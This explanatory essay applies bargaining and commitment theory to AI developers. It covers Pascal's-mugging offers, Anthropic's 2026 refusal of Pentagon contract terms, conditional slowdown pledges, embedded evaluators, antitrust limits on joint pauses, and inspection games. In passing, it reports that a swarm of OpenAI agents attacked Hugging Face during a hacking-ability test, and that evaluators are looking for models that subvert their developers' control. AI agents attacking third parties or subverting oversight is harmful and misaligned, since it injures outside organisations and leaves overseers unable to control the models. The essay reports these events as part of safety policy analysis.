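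The demands in this example are fixed. Abreu and Gul showed that when both sides can choose among many demands, the delay disappears as obstinate types become very rare. The more patient side then gets the larger share. A developer that loses value from delay twice as fast as the outsider gets only a third of the gain, so one that urgently needs chips shouldn't expect much from acting tough.

People behave somewhat like this in the laboratory. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2008) found that subjects imitated obstinate negotiators the researchers had added to the game.

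A developer makes a mistake if it waits for an outsider to give in when the outsider's real aim is delay. The outsider loses nothing by waiting, so it has no reason to concede, and every week that passes gives it the delay it wanted. A developer that suspects stalling should refuse outright and end the talks.

### Promises too large to ignore

An outsider can exploit Coleman's rule by promising more, because the threshold *L*/(*G* + *L*) falls towards zero as the promised gain *G* rises. If an outsider asks for chips worth $100 million and promises $1 trillion in return, then under the rule the developer should accept if the chance of payment is more than about 1 in 10,000. If the promise is $100 trillion, a chance of 1 in a million is enough. Few boards could be confident that the chance was smaller than that.

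*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents this problem as a short dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its value the next day. Pascal thinks there might be a 1-in-1,000 chance of that, which is too low to make the trade worthwhile. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in ten quadrillion, so the offer is worth 100 happy days on average. He hands over his wallet because it is worth only one happy day to him.

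One answer is that the size of a promise is evidence about whether the speaker will keep it. Bostrom's Pascal reasons this way about money, since he trusts a promise of 20,000 livres much less than a promise of 100. Baumann (2009) noted in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger never objects to this reasoning. But credibility has to fall quickly enough. If doubling the promise halves the chance that it will be kept, the average gain stays the same, and if the chance falls more slowly, the mugger can still win by naming a bigger number.

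A policy of ignoring threats doesn't solve the problem. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that this policy works when the mugger threatens to torture people but not when he promises a reward, because his offer then looks like a trade that benefits both sides.

AI developers may be especially exposed to a more realistic version. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint of beer and supports the request with plausible claims about how everyday actions could, with a tiny probability, affect humanity's long-term future. An investor could similarly tell a developer that accepting its money would raise the chance of a good future by one in a billion. Nobody could disprove this, or the claim that refusing the money would help by the same amount. When a developer estimates *G*, it should count only what the outsider has shown it can deliver.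 It will occasionally miss a very valuable offer, but otherwise anyone could take the developer's money by claiming a large enough benefit.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In February 2026 Anthropic refused contract terms from the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the main facts, most of which are undisputed.

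The Department had been using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. He would also stop other agencies, and anyone affiliated with the Department, from working with the company. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

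Under the baseline test, a new contract on new terms was an offer, because Anthropic had no right to the Department's business, but the plan to cut Anthropic off from other customers was a threat. The threat made refusing worse for Anthropic, which under Coleman's rule lowers the level of trust at which a developer should accept.

Shortly before the deadline, the Department sent revised wording. The full text doesn't seem to be public, so the evidence comes from the two sides. Anthropic complained that the new terms made virtually no progress on either limit, according to Finviz, an investor news site. Anthropic also said that language presented as a compromise came with legal wording that would let the Department disregard the limits at will. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said the Department had offered to acknowledge in writing the existing laws on surveillance and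 its own policies on autonomous weapons.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Because this is legal, a promise to obey the law wouldn't prevent it. A promise to follow the Department's weapons policy would protect Anthropic only until the Department changed the policy. Amodei refused on 26 February but offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

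### Was the Pentagon's offer a sham?

The wording is weak evidence of bad faith. On 9 January Hegseth had ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use", so the Department wasn't inventing a special term for Anthropic. Suppose that a department planning mass surveillance would have insisted on this wording 95% of the time, and one that simply disliked limits set by contractors would have done so 80% of the time. Starting from even odds, its insistence would raise the probability of a surveillance plan only to 54%. (These figures are invented, but it's hard to see how the second could be very low after Hegseth's order.)

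The Department also had a reason to worry about depending on Anthropic. Michael said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage restrictions. Another dispute arose after a military raid. Fortune (2026) reported that an executive at Palantir, a defence software company, had interpreted a question from Anthropic as disapproval of Claude's use in the raid and had told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing any such concern.

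An offer that the Department reportedly made late in the talks is more suspicious. In an internal memo that the press later published, Amodei reportedly wrote that the Department had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if Anthropic deleted one phrase, about analysing data acquired in bulk. That was the use that worried Anthropic most. An outsider that asks a developer to delete one specific protection probably cares about what that protection prevents. But the Department may have wanted the data for foreign intelligence, and Amodei was not a neutral witness.

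Michael accused Anthropic of using sincere negotiations for its own publicity. Each side thought the other had a hidden purpose. Anthropic didn't need to settle this, because it objected to the written terms of the contract. The Department was openly asking for permission to do things that Anthropic didn't want Claude to do, and Anthropic could refuse that request even if it was sincere.

### What refusal cost Anthropic

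At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Department up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The formal designation that followed was narrower. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covered only the use of Claude in work for the Department and left the vast majority of customers unaffected. But the Department cancelled the $200 million agreement, and more than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court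 that if all the measures stood, it could lose 50–100% of its defence-related revenue and billions of dollars in 2026, though it made this forecast while seeking the court's protection. Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March.

The Department still wanted Claude. On 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Later that month, the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

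Anthropic challenged the designation under two laws in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism, and she permanently blocked one designation, as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reported. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority didn't doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but said its motives were irrelevant under that law. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

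The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but not out of the rest of the government. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observed in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government only had to win once to create risks for Anthropic's customers. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). No outlet seems to have reported a decision since then.

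### Did OpenAI get a better deal?

Hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement. The contract allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's AI "for all lawful purposes" and described existing laws and policies on weapons and surveillance. OpenAI said it had much the same red lines as Anthropic and would protect them partly with technical safeguards it controlled. After criticism, Altman said in early March that the contract would also rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The agreement still appears to be in force.

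The blog post *Aligning Anthropic* collected critics' questions about how OpenAI could accept "all lawful use" and still claim to have the same limits, and how it would enforce its safeguards. In his memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater". He was describing a competitor that had just taken his customer, but he may have been right that a model can't easily tell whether a request to analyse data is part of mass surveillance.

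OpenAI's approach has one clear advantage, however. Lin found that Anthropic's limits on the Department were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see how the Department was using Claude. The contract's wording might therefore have made no difference if the Department was willing to break its word, or if it never intended to carry out mass surveillance. The wording mattered most with officials who would use any freedom the contract gave them but wouldn't openly breach it. That probably describes a lot of government lawyers, so Anthropic had a reasonable case for holding out.

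### Could Anthropic have refused more cheaply?

A quieter refusal might have done Anthropic less harm. Lin noted that nobody at the Department had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and she concluded that officials were punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The government maintained that it would have assessed the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly. Even if Lin is right, Anthropic would have lost some of its best evidence in court by staying silent, because that evidence came from officials' angry references to its statements.

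The offer to help with a handover seems to have been a good idea either way. It made clear that Anthropic was declining to sell something and wasn't trying to hold military operations hostage. It also helped Anthropic in court. Trump and Hegseth had accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the Department. Because the private talks had been respectful and Anthropic had offered an orderly handover, Lin took the accusation to be about public pressure, which supported her finding of retaliation. Anthropic also gave up little by making the offer, since it would have to leave anyway if the talks failed.

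Refusing may have shown future customers that Anthropic won't abandon its limits under pressure, but the Department was also showing other companies what to expect if they refused. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment, and Anthropic has argued that the appeals court's decision leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). If the decision stands, the next developer to receive such an ultimatum will have more to lose by refusing and may accept terms it trusts less.

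## When does a conditional reply protect the developer?

A developer that refuses every proposal to slow down can't be tricked into slowing alone, but it also gives up the chance to slow down alongside a sincere rival. A reply of "we will if you will" might keep that chance open. Whether this is safe depends mostly on how soon the developer can find out whether the rival is slowing down.

### A slowdown game

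After the rival's letter proposing a six-month delay, each company either slows down or races. The table uses the earlier gain of 100 and loss of 200. It covers both companies that prefer mutual restraint and companies that would rather defect, meaning race while the other slows.

| What happens | Company that prefers restraint | Company that would rather defect |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 100 | 100 |
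| It races while the other slows | 50 | 150 |
| Both race | 0 | 0 |
| It slows while the other races | −200 | −200 |

If both companies prefer restraint, each does best by copying the other. They may still both race because each expects the other to. Let *p* be the chance that the rival slows. Slowing is worth 100*p* − 200(1 − *p*) to the developer and racing is worth 50*p*, so it should slow only if *p* is above 80%. The threshold from Coleman's rule was two thirds because refusal was worth zero under that rule, whereas here a developer that races gains if its rival slows.

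If both companies would rather defect, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 0, although each would have got 100 if both had slowed. More trust doesn't help, because a company that is certain its rival will slow still does better by racing.

Now suppose the developer can see immediately whether the rival is slowing, and slows only while the rival does. The developer can no longer be the only one to slow, so it avoids the loss of 200. A rival that would rather defect can no longer gain 150 by racing while the developer slows, because the developer starts racing as soon as the rival does. The rival gets 100 if it slows and 0 if it races, so it slows too.

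In practice, the developer needs time to find out. Suppose the payoffs build up evenly over the six months and the developer takes a month to notice that the rival is still training. If the rival races from the first day, the developer loses about 33. The rival gains 25 in that month and nothing afterwards, compared with 100 for keeping the deal. Racing from the start would leave the rival better off only if discovery took more than four months.

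But the rival could slow for five months and race in the sixth. It would earn about 108, and the developer would find out only after the pause was over. A developer that expected this would race in the sixth month too, which would give both companies a reason to cheat in the fifth, and so on back to the first month. A pause with no fixed final month is therefore safer. The companies can renew the pause month by month, or the rival can post a bond that it would lose even if the breach were discovered later.

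If the developer can't observe the rival at all, replying "we will if you will" doesn't protect it. The rival can write back that it has stopped, and the developer still needs to be 80% sure that this is true before it stops too.

Imperfect observation helps a lot, however. Suppose an auditor catches 90% of rivals that keep racing and wrongly accuses 5% of those that have stopped. If the developer slows only after a clean report, its average payoff is 97.5 against a rival that stops and −20 against one that doesn't. If the rival is more than about 30% likely to stop, this is better than racing regardless of the report.

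The wording also matters, because if both companies say "we'll stop once you have stopped", neither will stop. They need a common stopping time, such as noon on 1 March, with an auditor at each site.

### Commitments that respond to other commitments

*Program Equilibrium* (Moshe Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. In the slowdown game, a company could submit a program that slows if the other program is identical and races otherwise. If both companies submit it, both slow. A company that submits anything else faces a racing opponent, so it can't get 150. This makes mutual restraint an equilibrium even in the prisoner's dilemma.

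Requiring identical text is fragile, because two sincere companies whose programs differed by a comma would race. *Robust Program Equilibrium* (Caspar Oesterheld, 2019) describes a program that tolerates such differences. With a small probability, say 5%, it slows without checking the other program. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its choice. Two such programs always slow, since the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that slows without checking. Against a program that always races, it loses only 10 on average.

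Tennenholtz's result depends on each company reading the program that will actually run, and on that program controlling what the company does. A published policy meets neither condition well, because the company's board can change or ignore it.

Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet (2010) studied commitments more generally, including contracts, in *A Commitment Folk Theorem*. If one company commits to copy its rival, and the rival commits to do the opposite of what the company does, no pair of actions satisfies both commitments. To avoid this, each commitment in their model responds to the other side's commitment, not to its eventual action, so it always gives a definite instruction. They proved that in a two-player game, voluntary commitments of this kind can support any average payoffs the game can produce, provided each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself.

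This includes some unfair deals. Suppose a rival that would rather defect commits to slow for only four fifths of the pause, and only if the developer slows for all of it. The developer would average 40 and the rival 110. Racing would bring the developer 0, so it does better by accepting. A rival that binds itself first can therefore use a conditional commitment to take more than its share. Under the earlier rule for unfair offers, the developer would accept such terms slightly less than 91% of the time, so that the rival expects less than the 100 it would get from a fair deal.

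Kalai and his colleagues assumed that both sides know the payoffs and that commitments bind. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) drops the first assumption. In the earlier cooling-system example, a developer that valued the system at $60 million failed to reach a deal with a supplier whose cost was $45 million, because both exaggerated. If the developer revealed its figure unconditionally, the supplier could ask for $59 million. The developer could instead make its disclosure conditional, revealing its figure only to a supplier that has committed to reveal its own cost and to trade at the midpoint. They would then trade at $52.5 million and gain $7.5 million each.

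DiGiovanni and Clifton showed that, under certain conditions, commitments like this can bring about every worthwhile deal without a mediator. This is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite, who assumed that neither side could prove its figure. The developer and supplier would need to disclose evidence they couldn't fake, such as audited accounts.

For most companies, the closest substitute for a readable program is a contract that a court will enforce. This works fairly well for a sale, but a six-month pause could be over long before a judge ruled on a breach, so the developer also needs terms that protect it without a lawsuit.

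### Conditions that a developer can use

The two sides can divide a deal into stages. If two developers agree to swap the results of ten safety tests, they can swap one at a time, so that a cheat gets at most one result without giving one in return. The stages shouldn't grow much larger towards the end, because an enemy of the kind Sobel described would behave well until the largest one. Small stages limit the loss but reveal little about the rival, so a developer that wants to learn whether its rival is sincere may need a riskier first step, as in Kydd's model.

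Escrow avoids the problem of who goes first. Each side gives its part of the exchange to a neutral agent, who releases both parts together. This works for money, source code or test results, as long as the agent can check that the deposit is genuine. A company can't deposit its promise not to train a model, though it can post a bond.

A conditional offer should usually have an expiry date. If the developer offers to slow whenever the rival does, and the rival's current training run ends in April, the rival can finish the run and accept in May, when it would give up much less by slowing. An offer that expires on 1 March prevents this. The deadline still has to leave enough time for a sincere rival to consult its board and lawyers, or the developer will learn nothing from a missed deadline.

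A developer might accept an investor's money without giving up control by offering shares with no votes, board seat or veto over its decisions. An investor who mainly wants a return loses little by agreeing, while one who wants influence will probably object. However, some honest investors want votes to protect their money, and influence can come from other parts of a contract. Microsoft's position at OpenAI, for example, includes intellectual property rights until 2032 and a share of revenue until 2030, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. A developer can also come to depend on an investor who has no votes, so it should ask what would happen if that investor declined to join its next funding round.

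### Conditions that manipulate

An outsider can make a generous promise at little risk by attaching a condition that will almost certainly never be met. Suppose a rival would lose 50 by slowing down, and it promises to do so if every other developer in the world slows down first. If there is a 1% chance of that, the rival's expected loss from the promise is 0.5. If the publicity is worth 2, the rival gains 1.5 on average, even though it never expects to have to slow down.

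Such a condition can also shift blame. A rival might promise to slow down if the developer opens its data centres to inspectors the rival chose. If the developer refuses, the rival can tell the press that it was ready to stop.

A rival may set a demanding condition in good faith because it can't slow down safely while others race. The developer can learn more by proposing an easier condition that still addresses the rival's stated worry, such as inspectors whom both companies accept. A rival that wants the deal should be interested. The developer should also look at what the rival does while waiting for its condition to be met, especially whether it takes useful steps that don't depend on anyone else.

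### The pacing pledges of 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic's research institute made an almost purely conditional promise. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the institute said the company expected to slow or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. The condition was demanding because it required several well-resourced companies in more than one country to stop on the same terms and verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would only change which company led. An open letter in 2023 had asked every developer to pause for six months, and none did.

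In July, during a test of their hacking abilities, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) cited this attack and AI's growing ability to build its successors as his reasons for slowing down. He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on pace. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access whatever its competitors did.

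Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, all responded within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned that a handful of entities shouldn't control the oversight.

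On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, the companies made another round of proposals. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described them two days later. The table sorts the main statements by what each speaker committed to.

| Statement | Kind | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June: it expects to slow if other leading developers verifiably do | Conditional promise | No verified joint slowdown announced |
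| Amodei, September: Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators | Unilateral act | Evaluators at work by mid-October |
| Amodei, September: companies should agree on limits to their pace | Proposal that depends on rivals and government | No agreement announced |
| Altman, September: OpenAI will admit evaluators too | Unilateral act, in reply to Anthropic's | Four groups signed up in November, with narrower access |
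| Musk, September: "Dario is right" | Endorsement | No specific promise to carry out |
| Hassabis, September: the essay's direction is correct | Endorsement | No specific promise to carry out |
| Amodei, November: Anthropic has put off training its next model | Unilateral act | Delay under way |
| Amodei, November: Congress should require waiting periods and be able to block training | Proposal that depends on government | No new law |
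| Altman and Brockman, November: companies should share limits on how capable AI becomes | Proposal that depends on rivals | No agreement announced |

So far, the companies have acted only where they didn't need anyone else. This is roughly what the slowdown game predicts, because a company gives up much less by admitting evaluators on its own than by slowing down on its own.

### What became of the embedded evaluators?

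Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. Without them or a similar arrangement, the other conditional promises would not be credible.

Anthropic's first partner was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in the partnership over five years, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic said it would pay for Accenture's work directly, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking for evaluators that had no other significant business with the companies they assessed.

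By mid-October Anthropic had also let in six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and says it takes no money from AI companies. They had company hardware, office space and about as much access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic kept customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models off limits. It can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public. The other evaluators have less access, and some need Anthropic's approval to publish.

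OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that each group gets the access its assessment requires, which can include source code and unfinished models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work.

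The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed these agreements but argued that they fall short of what Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a voluntary accord that the companies signed at the White House on 29 September, and didn't mention Altman's 12 September pledge. He seems to be right that the agreements fall short, because a four-month project with access suited to one task is useful but doesn't provide the ongoing access that an employee has.

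Anthropic had little leverage over how much access OpenAI offered, because its promise didn't depend on OpenAI's. If it had said "we'll admit evaluators with full access if you do", it could have held back when OpenAI offered less. But the two companies might then have spent the autumn negotiating over the definition of full access, without either admitting any evaluators. Going first was probably better, because Anthropic had little to lose by being the only one to admit them. This reasoning doesn't apply to a long pause, where a developer that goes first could lose its market position.

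### How much did Anthropic slow down by itself?

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five parts. It would require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build the next one. It would also let the government block the training or release of models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities.

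Anthropic's own steps were smaller. It plans to try a 14-day wait, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. It also postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next advanced model from November to January, and it is assigning more than 100 additional staff to safety work. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

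The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 roughly shows how much further Anthropic says it would go if the law bound its rivals too. A sincere company would behave this way because it risks falling behind if it waits alone, but so would a company that wanted credit for proposing strict rules it didn't expect Congress to pass.

The six-week delay is better evidence of sincerity, since Anthropic gave something up and asked for nothing in return. Still, outsiders can't easily tell whether the training run would have been ready in November. Anthropic said it needed the time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment (how well it behaves as intended), but a company might do both for commercial reasons. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* recounts that OpenAI had likewise paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack without waiting for its rivals, but OpenAI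 had an obvious need to find out what had gone wrong.

### Was regulation a manipulative condition?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, accused the companies of attaching a dishonest condition to their offer. In September he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, since they led the field. He wrote that demanding their preferred regulations in return for slowing down would "look like blackmail of the public and the political system". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post. After the November proposals he again alleged regulatory capture, meaning that established companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves. He argued that audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which large developers can absorb more easily than small ones.

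Other critics made similar arguments. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) described the evaluator proposal as a way to raise rivals' costs, because a company's self-imposed limit becomes an advantage if the state extends it to everyone else. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) added that Amodei's first essay left out product liability, which would make Anthropic pay for harm caused by its models.

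Amodei's second essay weakens that last objection. He wrote that obeying a new AI law shouldn't protect companies from liability, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company that wanted only to keep out competitors would have little reason to ask for this. Anthropic also let evaluators in and delayed its training run without any new law, so it wasn't waiting for Congress to act before taking any safety measures.

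Sacks's argument also has a gap. He told the two companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". But such an agreement between competitors might be illegal, and a company that slowed by itself would risk the worst outcome in the slowdown game. Sacks also said that if the companies didn't slow, everyone would know that their appeal had been a bid for regulatory capture. By that test, a company with a good reason not to slow alone would look as guilty as one that had been bluffing.

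His point about small developers still holds. Rules can be too expensive for start-ups even if the people who proposed them are sincere, and Congress could exempt small companies whatever it thinks of Amodei's motives.

### What does antitrust law allow?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn an agreement to limit output without hearing any justification. A joint pause could be treated the same way, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products. Felstead doubts that a safety argument would make the pause lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence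 as contrary to the Act's basic policy.

The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead compares three versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers stop work on a model that fails a safety test. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little risk. If the companies sign a pact, the risk is high. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, they have a better defence, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

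A conditional reply protects a developer from a cheating rival only if it includes definite terms, verification and a penalty for defecting. But the same features would help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement.

Amodei asked for help with this in September. He wanted an antitrust waiver so that competing developers could discuss joint limits on their pace, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Huamani and Chan reported that Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few powerful companies from one country write the rules under a waiver.

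Amodei and Altman can both be right, because they were talking about different activities. A company can test its models, admit evaluators or delay a release without asking a rival. It can probably share some technical warnings too. In 2014 the federal antitrust agencies said properly designed sharing of information about cyberattacks was unlikely to be a problem, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests this as a model for AI safety. But the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate their pace or release dates, which is what Amodei wanted to discuss.

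Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety, but he offered to meet any leading developer with a concern. The Justice Department can review a specific plan and say whether it currently intends to challenge it. Its answer wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can sue for triple damages. Only a law requiring developers to stop would remove most of the problem, because companies that obey a legal requirement aren't conspiring.

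A developer that receives a rival's private letter proposing a six-month delay shouldn't write back "we will if you will". After taking legal advice, it could reply: "We can't discuss our training schedule with a competitor. We'd be willing to join you in asking the Justice Department whether a slowdown checked by independent auditors would be lawful. Please let us know by 15 January. Until then, we'll keep making our own decisions." An insincere rival could accept this as easily as a sincere one, so acceptance would be weak evidence of sincerity. But the developer would keep training and wouldn't have disclosed its plans, so a rival that only wanted to slow it down would gain very little.

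## What can be checked, and what does checking give away?

Independent auditors can protect a developer from a cheating rival only if the rival's promise is about something the auditors can observe. A developer can check some facts about an outsider in an afternoon, but others take months, and nobody can observe the outsider's motive directly.

### Facts, conduct and motives

Present facts include whether a bidder has the money, who owns the bidder and whether its negotiator has authority to sign. The developer should get these from someone other than the outsider. It can call the bidder's bank on a number it looked up itself, search company registers for the owners, and ask for the board resolution that authorises the negotiator. Some of the students who stalled in Glozman's experiment claimed they had no power to sign, so it's best to confirm the negotiator's authority before the first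 meeting. The developer should check these facts again just before signing, because they can change. For example, an investor can withdraw after the bank has confirmed the bidder's funds.

Future conduct is harder to check, because nobody can know in advance whether a rival will keep a promise. An auditor can only watch what the rival does afterwards, and the promise has to be specific enough to measure. An auditor could check "this data centre will draw less than 20 megawatts until 1 September", but not "we'll slow down".

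The developer has to infer the motive from what the outsider does. It can test the offer by making a counteroffer that serves the stated purpose but not the suspected one. If a research group asks for a copy of a model to study its safety, the developer can offer supervised access on the developer's own computers. A group that wants to copy the model will probably refuse. An honest group might also refuse if its research involves altering the model in ways the developer's system doesn't allow, so the developer should ask why.

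### How often should a developer check?

Game theorists developed inspection games in the 1960s to study arms control treaties. Suppose that each offer a developer receives includes a claim it could check. An outsider that lies gains 10 if the developer doesn't check and loses 30 if it does. If the developer checks with probability *c*, lying earns an average of

10(1 − *c*) − 30*c* = 10 − 40*c*,

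which is zero when *c* is 1/4. Checking slightly more than a quarter of offers therefore removes the incentive to lie.

But the developer may not want to check that often. Suppose a check costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20 if the claim is false. If a share *d* of claims are false, a check saves 20*d* on average, so it's worth the cost only if *d* is above 5%. If nobody lied, the developer would stop checking, and lying would become worthwhile again. If more than 5% of claims were false, the developer would check every offer, and the lying would stop. In equilibrium, the developer checks a quarter of offers, and 5% of claims are false.

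If the penalty triples to 90, checking 10% of offers is enough to make lying break even. But a check still costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20, so the developer is willing to skip some checks only when no more than 5% of claims are false. The heavier penalty therefore reduces checking from 25% to 10% and leaves the amount of lying unchanged. *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) draws the same conclusion about crime and policing.

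Better checks reduce lying in this model. If a check cost 0.5, only 2.5% of claims would be false. If a check cost 1 but detected only half of all lies, the share of false claims would rise to 10%, and the developer would have to check half of all offers.

There are good reasons to keep penalties. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009), Heiko Rauhut tested an inspection game in which some people could steal and others could pay to inspect them. Harsher punishments reduced inspections, as the theory predicts, but also reduced stealing, which the theory doesn't predict. The theoretical result also changes if the developer receives the penalty, for example from a bond. A check that exposes a lie is then worth 50 to the developer instead of 20, and the share of false claims falls to 2%.

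Penalties also help a developer that can commit to checking. In the equilibrium above, the developer loses an average of 1 per offer to lies and checks together. If outsiders knew that it would always check just over 25% of offers, none would lie, and its only loss would be about 0.25 per offer from the checks. A penalty of 90 would reduce that loss to about 0.10. Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector can gain by announcing a policy and sticking to it. A developer could do this by paying an auditor in advance for a fixed number of random checks, so that it isn't tempted to skip them when every offer looks honest.

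### Which claims should it check?

In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), Robert Townsend asked when a lender should check a borrower who says he can't pay. We can apply his answer to a start-up that licenses a developer's model. Suppose the start-up's revenue is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100 million, only the start-up sees the figure, and an audit costs $5 million.

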